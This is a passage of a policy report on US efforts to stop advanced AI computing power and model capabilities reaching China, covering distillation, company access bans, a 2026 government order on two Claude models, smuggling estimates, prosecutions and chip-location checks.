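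- Trade secret law covers information obtained by misrepresentation, but it expressly allows reverse engineering. A model's hidden reasoning is a better candidate for protection than answers the company sells to anyone who pays.
- Copyright is a poor fit, since US law doesn't protect text without a human author. OpenAI's terms also give customers whatever rights it has in the output.

The House committee wants the Justice Department to consider prosecutions under the hacking law and the Economic Espionage Act. But it admits that some of the conduct it describes "exploits newer seams that existing law does not always reach cleanly".

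### Company bans on Chinese-owned customers

Export law doesn't generally require American AI companies to refuse Chinese customers, so each has set its own policy. Anthropic's is the strictest. It doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and since September 2025 it has also refused companies elsewhere that are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or certain other countries. This ownership rule resembles BIS's Affiliates Rule, except that the owner doesn't have to be on a government list.

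OpenAI blocks access from mainland China and Hong Kong but lets some Chinese-owned companies use its models in places where it thinks it can enforce its terms. Google allows use of its models in Singapore and Hong Kong under policies that forbid distillation. According to the Atlantic Council, the *Financial Times* reported that both companies had supplied Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Those sales appear to have been legal, because the headquarters test covers advanced chips and has no equivalent for access to a model. In June 2026 OpenAI suspended users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation.

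Anthropic's ban removes the easiest route, but most of the activity the company disclosed came from fraudulent accounts and resellers, which an ownership rule can't stop unless the company can identify who is behind them. A ban that works also turns away customers who only wanted to use the product.

### The Fable 5 letter

In June 2026 the US government briefly tried to control access to AI models directly. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, BIS sent it an "is informed" letter ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably separate foreign users from Americans, so it shut off both models for everyone, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's foreign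 employees (Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

According to Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, the letter apparently followed a warning from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, that users could get around the model's safeguards. Distillation doesn't seem to have been the reason for the letter, but it would have barred foreign distillers along with everyone else abroad.

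BIS didn't publish the letter, so its legal basis is still unclear. Chris McGuire, the former official who has criticised BIS's chip policy, told Schneider that there were probably ways to regulate access through an online service, but that it was hard to tell without seeing the letter. The EAR's usual rule on disclosures to foreign nationals covers controlled technology and source code, but a person who asks Claude a question receives neither its source code nor its weights. BIS may have used broader powers or stretched the usual rule to cover such access, and no court had to decide the matter.

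On 30 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that the two models no longer needed a licence for "export, reexport, or in-country transfer", including disclosure to foreign nationals (Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). Access returned the next day. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation and advises AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

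A control on distillation would have to keep a model away from Chinese developers without cutting off other customers. BIS showed that it could shut off a model within hours, but not that it could do so selectively.

### Bills in Congress

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, introduced on 15 April 2026 according to The Next Web, would punish companies that distill American models. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later. The government would have 180 days to identify foreign companies that had extracted American models' abilities, and the networks that supplied their fraudulent accounts. It would publish their names, and BIS and other agencies would vote on whether to add them to the Entity List. The president could also freeze their assets, but wouldn't have to. Just Security defends that discretion as a source of bargaining power, since the president could choose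 not to freeze a company's assets if it stopped distilling.

Freezing a company's assets would be a stronger penalty than adding it to the Entity List, because it would generally forbid Americans to do any business with the company, including selling it access to a model. The Entity List restricts items subject to the EAR, so a listing would make it harder for the company to buy hardware but might not bar it from buying a model's outputs. Z.AI had been on the list for well over a year when, according to the September advisory, it extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus.

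The House Select Committee on the CCP would go further and make "adversarial distillation" a category of controlled technology transfer. Its proposed definition covers extraction that gets around access controls, uses false or unauthorised credentials, or breaks terms of service that forbid using outputs to train a competing system. Breaking the terms would be enough on its own, so an AI company could widen an export control by rewriting them, and a start-up in Canada that openly trained on Claude's answers would meet the definition as easily as DeepSeek. If the definition also required deception, it would exclude the Canadian start-up, but it would also exclude a Chinese company that bought the answers openly from a willing supplier.

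## How much restricted computing power has moved, and by which route?

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that Chinese AI companies would have as much computing power as 4.6 million H100s by the end of the year. About 24 percent of it would come from chips they rent abroad and 22 percent from smuggled chips, according to *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026), a South Korean report on the estimates. Each share is equivalent to roughly a million H100s.

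Nobody outside government can count the chips directly. Exporters file details of their shipments with US authorities, but the filings are confidential. Many chips also pass through distributors and then a large, scattered network of small resellers (Avellar and Grunewald, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026). Researchers therefore work from customs statistics, court papers, company accounts and interviews, and their totals differ widely.

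### H100 equivalents

Most researchers convert different chips to a common unit, the H100 equivalent:

H100 equivalents = number of chips × (the chip's 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

An A100 counts as about 0.3, an H20 as 0.15, an H200 as 1 and a B200 as about 2.3. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns that counting operations doesn't fully measure computing power. The unit ignores memory bandwidth, so it undervalues the H20 for running trained models.

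### Legal sales

Chinese companies bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's launch in 2024 and the US restriction of April 2025, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Epoch converts this to nearly 1.5 million H20s, or about 220,000 H100 equivalents. These figures leave out the A800s and H800s that Nvidia sold earlier.

The count of H200s differs widely depending on whether it covers approved sales, arrivals in Hong Kong or arrivals in mainland China. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology cited an estimate that the new licensing policy would allow sales of just under a million. According to Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, BIS then approved 879,000 chips and around 600,000 reportedly reached Hong Kong, but only about 40,000 had entered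 mainland China by November. Treating approvals as mainland deliveries therefore overstates deliveries about twentyfold.

### Smuggled chips

In 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or possibly a few thousand, would be smuggled into China that year. Its 2025 report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, put the number for 2024 at anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000.

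CNAS simulated two kinds of smuggling for the later estimate. In one, shell companies re-export small batches that they buy from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud providers as fronts, buy in bulk and re-export some of the chips. CNAS also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. It called these data "patchy and likely unreliable", and several sellers may have been advertising the same chips.

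Epoch's newer, more detailed estimate has a median of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

Epoch blended two calculations. One starts with publicly alleged cases of diversion, totaling about 282,000 H100 equivalents. The cases involving Super Micro and Megaspeed account for nearly 90 percent of that total. Epoch lowers the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scales it up to account for undetected smuggling.

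The total depends most on how much smuggling comes to light, as a simplified calculation shows. Three-quarters of the Super Micro figure, half of the Megaspeed figure and all of the rest add up to about 190,000. Epoch's middle estimate is that such reports are 80 percent accurate, which leaves 152,000 before counting any smuggling that has not come to light.

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total |
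|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 million |

Epoch's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. Nobody has measured that rate, and Epoch's middle value of 25 percent draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

The Megaspeed figure is also doubtful. It represents about 50,000 chips that Nvidia couldn't find in an audit, but Grunewald notes that Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of them. Leaving Megaspeed out would lower the 610,000 in the table to about 430,000.

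Epoch's other calculation multiplies the number of grey-market sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Sales per seller are much harder to estimate, and Epoch's range is about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The median estimate is 700,000 chips.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated a similar total of 452,000 through 2025. The estimates are not fully independent. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024 and Epoch AI used CNAS's assumptions about sellers, so if CNAS was wrong about the grey market, the later estimates are probably wrong in the same direction.

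According to Grunewald, two people who know a Megaspeed executive told The Information that she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is more than the roughly 157,000 chips in all the cases on Epoch's list, though some chips may be included in both figures. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

Nanos and colleagues, citing SemiAnalysis's data, put the restricted Nvidia chips in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be 1.1 million H100s. Newer chips do more work per kilowatt, so the total computing power could approach that of 1.9 million H100s. SemiAnalysis compares the number of chips leaving factories with the data centres it can find outside China, but much of its data is private.

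### The C4ADS study

In September 2026 C4ADS published a study that counted only the chips it could find in documents. It used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to trace three routes into China.

Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, according to the government records. They bought the chips as part of larger contracts worth millions of dollars, through companies that C4ADS calls "uncredentialed". Most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry. The records are good evidence that restricted chips are for sale in China, but a purchase record alone doesn't establish when a chip entered the country, and an A100 could have arrived legally before October 2022.

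C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted chips in the trade data that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, or roughly the price of one eight-chip server. At $25,000 a chip, the shipments would contain about 540 H100s. All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) used the same method and found six shipments worth $642,060 to two Chinese companies, some of which C4ADS may also have counted.

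The third route is opaque ownership, and the example is Megaspeed. C4ADS cites press reports that Megaspeed brought $4.6 billion of imports into Southeast Asia, about 300 times the value of everything C4ADS found on the other two routes. That figure doesn't show how much went on to China. Apart from those imports, the study documents about 600 restricted chips that reached Chinese buyers or were on their way to them.

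C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the problem, because it searched only six months of government records and counted only chips named in the documents. That is surely right, but the study gives no way to estimate the size of the undercount.

### Malaysia's imports

Taiwan's exports of computers to Malaysia rose from $402 million in March 2024 to $1.87 billion in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025), which also uses Taiwanese official data, gives $2.4 billion for March 2025. It also reports that Malaysia imported $6.45 billion worth of graphics processors in the first four months of 2025, more than in all of 2024.

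These statistics show how much arrived, but they don't identify the final user or reveal whether the goods stayed. There are several innocent explanations for the rise:

- Buyers were stocking up before the AI Diffusion Rule's May 2025 deadline.
- Malaysia was building data centres very quickly. Approved investment in them went from 1.25 billion ringgit in 2021 to 95.8 billion in the first half of 2026 alone, according to Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*.
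- Malaysia also assembles servers for export. TrendForce (2025) reports that Super Micro's plant in Johor can make 5,000 racks a month, so some imported chips leave again inside finished machines.

Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, because a trader has reason to lie to customs in Malaysia but much less reason to lie in China, where selling the chips is legal. At the prices in Epoch's case list, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 130,000 to 180,000 H100 equivalents.

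The gap has other possible causes. China records where goods were made, while exporting countries usually record where the goods are going. If a company assembles a server in Johor and ships it through Singapore, China may count it as Malaysian even though Malaysia counted it as an export to Singapore. The customs category also includes ordinary servers.

Nanos and colleagues find a much larger mismatch with Taiwan, as China reports 75 times as much server trade as Taiwan does. They accept that the recording rules explain such gaps, but argue from the prices that many of the goods are AI servers. The Malaysian and Indonesian shipments average $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, far more than an ordinary server costs. Nanos and colleagues put the value visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

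The prices are good evidence of what the machines were, but not that anyone smuggled them, because licensed H200s also come from Taiwan and would appear in the same Chinese figures. At $30,000 each, the 40,000 of them in mainland China would account for about $1.2 billion.

False declarations cause the opposite error. A researcher looking at server exports would have missed the falsely labelled shipment that Fortune described.

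### Purchases by Chinese subsidiaries

According to an anonymous estimate, hundreds of thousands of chips went to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, but it is unclear whether the figure counts chips or servers. Tom's Hardware repeated it with "chips" in the headline and "servers" in the text. At eight chips to a server, the second version would mean eight times as many chips.

The lower version of the claim, 200,000 chips, is at least possible. Megaspeed paid an average of about $34,000 a chip. At that price, 200,000 chips would cost $6.8 billion, about as much as Malaysia's imports of graphics processors in the first four months of 2025. But aggregate import statistics don't include the nationality of a buyer's parent company, so they can't confirm the claim.

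The 366 percent rise was in March 2025, two months before the uncertainty about subsidiaries began, so the dates don't fit Tom's Hardware's further suggestion that these purchases could explain it.

### Rented capacity

Published deals give a minimum for how much restricted computing power has moved. Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan provide about as much computing power as 34,000 H100s, and INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia about as much as 5,800. Together, these two contracts, which Tan describes as legal at the time, provide as much computing power as all the licensed H200s in mainland China.

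According to Teoh, people in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. If that half ran only AI chips, it could power between 500,000 and 875,000 H100 equivalents, on the same assumptions as before. This range is a rough ceiling, and the true number must be lower because data centres also run ordinary servers.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the computing power China rents worldwide between 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents. The lower bound comes from deals that journalists have reported. The upper bound is an estimate of all the AI chips available for rent anywhere, so it would be right only if China were renting every one. The Institute for Progress's figure of about a million is close to the lower bound. The institute expected rented capacity to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027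 if the trend before the November 2026 rule had continued.

*Recursive Self-Denial*, a study of US policy options by the research firm Rhodium Group, models the effect of stopping remote access and smuggling and withdrawing the H200 licences. In 2027, the US would have 12 times as much computing power as Chinese firms, instead of 6 times. If policy did not change, Chinese firms would therefore get about half of their computing power that year by those three routes.

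### Counting the same chip twice

Suppose a Chinese firm's shell company buys 1,000 H100s, installs them in Malaysia and rents them to a developer in Shanghai. The chips belong in the figures for Malaysian imports, purchases by subsidiaries and rented capacity, so adding those figures together would count each chip three times. If an auditor then failed to find the chips, someone might count them again as smuggled.

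Some of Megaspeed's chips have probably been counted as both rented and smuggled. All 136,000 could appear in an estimate of rented capacity, while Epoch includes up to 50,000 of them in its estimate of smuggling. Rental and smuggling can also overlap inside China. According to Grunewald, financing filings indicate that Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers in China from a drone distributor, though Moonshot disputes the filings.

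Totals for China also differ in what they count. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 in China, based on where the chips ended up. Epoch AI also has a database that counts chips by owner, so it would assign a Malaysian company's chips to that company even if Alibaba used all of them. The Institute for Progress includes chips that Chinese companies use abroad, so its total is higher.

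### Why distillation doesn't fit the scale

One could try to measure distillation by the computing power needed to produce the answers. The first three campaigns that Anthropic disclosed might have yielded 33 billion tokens, on the assumption used earlier. A model needs roughly two operations per active weight for each token. For a model with 100 billion active weights:

2 × 100 billion × 33 billion = 6.6 × 10²¹ operations

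A single H100 running at full speed would take about 930 hours. Real systems run well below full speed and also have to process the questions, but even a hundred times as many hours would be only about 3% of the 2.79 million chip-hours DeepSeek used to train V3.

That number is a poor measure of what the distillers gained, because the answers are valuable due to the far larger effort that went into training the teacher model. A better measure would be how much training the answers saved the student model's developer, but outsiders can't work that out.

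### The estimates by route

The figures below are in H100 equivalents unless the table lists another unit. They cover different dates and partly overlap, so they can't be added together.

| Route | Estimate | Quality of evidence | Legal status at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 sales, 2024 to April 2025 | 220,000 | Good: Nvidia's sales | Lawful without a licence |
| Licensed H200s in mainland China, to November 2026 | 40,000 | Fair: one researcher's estimate, in line with reported deliveries | Lawful with a licence |
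| Purchases by Chinese-owned companies abroad, May 2025 to May 2026 | Possibly hundreds of thousands of chips | Poor: one anonymous source | Licence required, according to BIS, but some exporters were unsure |
| Chips rented abroad, end of 2026 | About 1 million | Good for some individual deals, weak for the total | Usually lawful before 19 November 2026 |
| Smuggled chips, to the end of 2025 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Good for some individual cases, weak for the total | Unlawful |
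| Distillation | No meaningful figure | Allegations about the number of queries | Usually outside export controls, but often a breach of contract |

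## How well has enforcement worked?

Since August 2025, US prosecutors have brought criminal charges over roughly $3 billion worth of AI chips and servers, about four-fifths of it in a single case. Nearly all of these cases depend on false paperwork. BIS has also collected large civil fines, mostly in cases involving chipmaking equipment.

### What would count as success

Enforcement could deter smuggling, slow it down, make smuggled chips more expensive, catch offenders or punish them. Outsiders can measure punishment fairly well, because the government publishes charges, guilty pleas and settlements. They can measure detection only partly, since nobody knows how many shipments went undetected.

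Chip prices could show whether smuggling has become more expensive. The 56 restricted chips that C4ADS found in Chinese procurement records cost about $30,000 each, close to the ordinary price of an H100. That suggests the buyers paid little extra, but the sample is tiny and mixes different chips.

Deterrence and delay leave almost no public record, and the US government hasn't proposed a way to measure them. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS's November 2026 rule doesn't establish how much diversion new licences would stop compared with better enforcement of the old ones.

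### The criminal cases

Everything in this table is an allegation, except where a defendant has pleaded guilty.

| Case | Goods | False description | First alleged conduct to public charges | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, Los Angeles | Chips worth tens of millions of dollars | Uncontrolled goods for Singapore and Malaysia | 34 months | Charges announced |
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | Nvidia chips, with $3.89 million in payments from China | Chips for users in Malaysia and Thailand | 26 months | Charges announced |
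| Operation Gatekeeper, Houston | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s | "Adapters" under an invented brand | 2 to 3 years | One guilty plea, two others charged |
| Super Micro, New York | About $2.5 billion of servers | Servers for a company in Southeast Asia | 29 months | One guilty plea, three others charged |
| EarthMade, Los Angeles | More than $300 million of servers | Servers for permitted users | About 3 years | Charges announced |

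In August 2025, prosecutors accused Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang of exporting chips to China through their California company, ALX. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, at least 21 shipments went to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, but the money came from Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one Chinese company, and none came from the supposed recipients. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* adds that the defendants set up ALX 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips, and classified controlled chips as EAR99. ALX also failed an end-use check in Singapore, in which BIS tries to confirm that goods are where the exporter said they would be. Agents later found messages on the defendants' phones about sending chips through Malaysia to evade the controls.

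Operation Gatekeeper targeted a network accused of relabelling chips. Prosecutors allege that the network bought chips through front buyers, who claimed to have customers in the United States, Taiwan or Thailand. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, workers at American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with the made-up brand "SANDKYAN", following instructions from a Chinese-language group chat. A new label doesn't change a chip's classification, so an H100 described as an adapter in shipping papers is still a 3A090 chip. One defendant, who had received more than $50 million from China, pleaded guilty. The Justice Department announced the operation on 8 December 2025, the same day President Trump said he would allow licensed H200 sales to China.

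The Super Micro case is much larger. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker, and two associates had a Southeast Asian company order servers as the supposed end user. A logistics company then allegedly repackaged the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, but the Justice Department gives a figure for only part of the diversion, at least $510 million worth over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

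To hide the missing servers, the defendants allegedly set up thousands of non-working replicas in rented warehouses. Super Micro's auditors visited in August 2025 and a Commerce Department officer that December. Security cameras recorded two men preparing for the officer's visit by using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. Prosecutors identified one of them as Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor, who pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice (AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026)). The court will sentence Sun in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, hasn't appeared in court (Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026)).

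On 8 December 2026, prosecutors unsealed a new indictment (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). According to *US Charges Three Men Over Alleged $2.5 Billion Nvidia Server Diversion* (Faisal, 2026), it adds a Chinese citizen, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, and alleges that the group obtained servers for Megaspeed and other customers. Epoch AI had treated Super Micro and Megaspeed as separate cases, so its tally of alleged smuggling may count some servers twice.

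The EarthMade case became public in October 2026, when agents arrested the company's owner, Greg Lui. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) quotes a prosecutor's allegation that Lui used false paperwork and shipped through third countries. According to the indictment, as reported in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026), two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million in ten months of 2024, although a shipping company would have little use for AI servers. One order was for 27 servers for $7.6 million, or about $280,000 each, roughly the price of a server with eight H100s.

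Prosecutors have also charged people over purchases allegedly meant for China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an alleged plan to buy chips from a California company and ship them through Thailand. The House committee says the attempted order was for 750 servers worth $170 million.

The table's time gaps overstate how long detection took, because investigators usually work in secret before prosecutors file charges. But the gaps are still long for hardware that becomes outdated so quickly. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for tracking chips, notes that investigators in cases like these worked backwards from shipping and payment records and got no reports from the chips themselves.

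### Civil settlements

BIS can fine a company without proving that it meant to break the law. In January 2026 Exyte, a German engineering company, agreed to pay $1.5 million because its Shanghai affiliate had helped to supply the Chinese foundry SMIC, which is on the Entity List. The goods were 884 flowmeters, pressure sensors and similar parts for a chip factory, all classified as EAR99 and worth about $2.85 million in total. Local Chinese suppliers handled the transactions. The affiliate knew that SMIC would use the parts, but BIS accepted that it hadn't understood that the transactions needed a licence, according to JD Supra's *Export Enforcement Update*.

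Akin Gump's *New Updates for 09-Jan-2026* (2026) places the transfers between March 2021 and March 2022, so BIS settled with Exyte nearly four years after the last one. The company kept its export privileges.

A month later Applied Materials, a large American maker of chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay $252 million. It had begun building machines in Massachusetts, finished them in South Korea and sent them to SMIC without a licence. Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* counts 56 violations between November 2020 and July 2022. Dividing the work between two countries didn't take the machines outside US jurisdiction, and the mistake cost the company twice the goods' $126 million value. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) describes flawed legal interpretations as a current BIS target, alongside deliberate diversion.

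Two other settlements involved Chinese buyers on the Entity List. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. Coastal PVA Technology agreed in April 2026 to pay $1.7 million for selling EAR99 items, according to Mondaq's *BIS Settles With Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer That Exported EAR99 Technology*.

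Almost every case in a review by Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and export risks, involved goods for SMIC. Such cases are easier to bring than AI chip cases, because BIS can name the buyer, and the seller usually knew who the buyer was. AI chips may pass through several resellers before anyone breaks the law.

### Which routes produce cases

The criminal cases all involve people who allegedly lied about what they were shipping or who would get it. Nvidia sold the H20 openly, so prosecutors had nothing similar to charge. Ordinary rental of chips abroad hasn't led to prosecutions either, since BIS had said for years that computing services were not exports. The Megaspeed allegations in the new indictment concern servers that went to China, not the company's rental business.

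Purchases by Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries between May 2025 and May 2026 are harder to prosecute. BIS says that these purchases needed licences, but a prosecutor would have to show that a seller knew this at a time when even export lawyers found the rules confusing. BIS also hasn't announced a penalty in the TSMC case, more than two years after the company's dies were discovered in Huawei processors. The number of prosecutions is therefore a better measure of how often people used false papers and got caught than of how much computing power Chinese companies obtained.

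### Why knowledge is hard to prove

Regulators can impose a civil fine without proving intent, but prosecutors in a criminal case must prove that the person acted wilfully, which broadly means knowing that the conduct was unlawful.

Companies further up the supply chain have more protection. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia or a server maker isn't liable for what happens after a resale unless it had "knowledge" that the reseller intended to divert the chips. But a company that sees warning signs has a duty to ask questions.

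Suppose a server maker sells to a distributor, which sells to a reseller, which sells to a Malaysian company that ships the servers to Shenzhen. The Malaysian company has broken US law. To hold the server maker responsible, the government needs evidence that someone there was aware of a high probability of diversion at the time of the sale. The server maker can produce a signed statement naming a Malaysian end user, and the people who know it was false may be in countries where American investigators can't compel them to talk.

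In the Super Micro case, one of the accused sat on the company's board. But prosecutors haven't charged the company, and they say the defendants deceived its compliance team. Super Micro says its current senior leaders didn't know about the scheme.

Elaborate concealment makes cases easier to prosecute. A trader may have an innocent explanation for selling to an unfamiliar Malaysian company, but probably has none for moving serial numbers onto fake servers.

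### BIS's resources and the size of penalties

Congress raised BIS's budget by 23 percent for fiscal year 2026, to about $235 million, and set aside several million dollars for semiconductor enforcement. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for 2027. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would be enough and also blame BIS's outdated technology. In 2025 BIS had fewer than 600 staff for all its work, and CNAS reported that a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia.

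Inspectors also need to know what should be in a building. BIS has records of how many chips an exporter has shipped, but most buyers don't have to keep an inventory of what they still hold. During the Commerce Department's inspection in the Super Micro case, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of the company's representatives against those the company submitted beforehand, look for signs of tampering and make sure the equipment works.

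The House Select Committee on the CCP concluded in April 2026 that "deterrence is failing" because criminal violations are very hard to prove, enforcement lacks resources, and smuggling AI hardware is more profitable than ever. It also argued that tight legal caps on civil fines give exporters little incentive to investigate their customers.

A maximum fine of twice the deal's value is large compared with the profit on a sale, but it looks much smaller if BIS is unlikely to catch offenders. Ignoring prison and other penalties:

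Expected fine = chance of being caught × 2 × value of the deal

If the maximum fine is twice the value of a deal, a company that makes a 30 percent profit would lose money on average only if its chance of being caught were above 15 percent. At the 25 percent detection rate that Epoch AI guessed, the expected fine would be half the value of the deal. But BIS often settles for less than the maximum. Exyte paid about 53 percent of the value of its goods, and with a fine that size and the same detection rate, the expected fine would be about 13 percent of the deal. A shell company may not have the money to pay a fine.

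Individuals have more to fear, because each violation of the Export Control Reform Act carries up to 20 years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), which covers the Janford case. But defendants must first be within reach of a US court, and Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges.

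The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presents its enforcement record as tough. It stressed that the Applied Materials fine was the largest the law allowed, and that the company must also conduct several audits of its export compliance. The fine was bigger than BIS's budget for the year, but less than 1 percent of Applied Materials' annual revenue of about $28 billion. After Lui's arrest, BIS's enforcement chief, David Peters, said the bureau would use "all lawful means" to hold violators accountable.

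The public record doesn't show whether the growing number of cases reflects weak deterrence, as the House committee concluded, or better detection. The committee's proposals would help either way. It wants higher penalties, more staff, and a requirement that chief executives personally certify high-risk licence applications, with criminal liability for knowing or reckless falsehoods. Certification would make it easier to prove knowledge, but only for sales that need a licence.

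### Can a chip prove where it is?

Avellar and Grunewald reviewed ten ways of checking chips, buyers and uses that could be ready within about a year. These are their ratings for some of the main ones.

| Method | Effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Checking export documents | Low | Forged papers |
| Checking customers more thoroughly | Medium | Works before the sale, not afterwards |
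| Inspecting by video | Medium | Staged or AI-generated footage |
| Visiting the site | High | Cost and staged equipment |
| Recalling random chips | High | Work for embassy staff and possible fakes |
| Timing a chip's replies | High | Works only when the chip is running and online |

Random recall is simple. BIS would pick a serial number and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate. If a fifth of an owner's chips had gone missing, 20 random requests would have a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them:

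1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.99

The method would be much less useful against an owner who had sold only a few chips out of thousands. BIS would also need a central register of who owns which chip, and it doesn't have one.

Timing a chip's replies could provide much more frequent checks. A trusted server sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with a secret key that is unique to it, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, or 100 kilometres there and back, so:

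Maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × reply time in milliseconds

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it can't be more than 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds.

Developers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is working on its own for Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The highest annual figure is about the price of 45 servers like those Lui allegedly ordered.

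The weakness is that honest replies vary. Internet traffic takes indirect routes and sometimes waits in queues, so the server has to allow extra time. A smuggler could use that allowance to answer from farther away over a fast private line. Rajaraman and colleagues express this as:

Distance a smuggler can hide = 100 km × (longest accepted reply time − fastest honest reply time)

In one paper's simulations, reply times over an ordinary 5G connection varied by about 39 milliseconds, enough to hide a chip 3,900 kilometres away. The paper's proposed design puts a 5G radio inside the chip's package, which cuts the variation to 2.6 milliseconds and the distance to 260 kilometres. Nobody has built it yet, and every approved data centre would need a private 5G network.

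The design also makes a chip stop working if it can't renew its permission to run. It rejects about one legitimate reply in a thousand, so a data centre with 10,000 chips that each check in hourly would see about 240 failures a day. Each failure would normally cause only a short interruption, but many customers would still object. Nvidia has argued that hardware with a built-in off switch would give hackers a target. This objection is serious for designs that can disable a chip, but weaker for a timing check that only reports a location.

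Nvidia's current monitoring software is optional, and Rajaraman and colleagues point out that an operator can remove it. Timing checks also don't work while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when they were allegedly diverted in most of these cases. A central register could still help by flagging chips that never came online.

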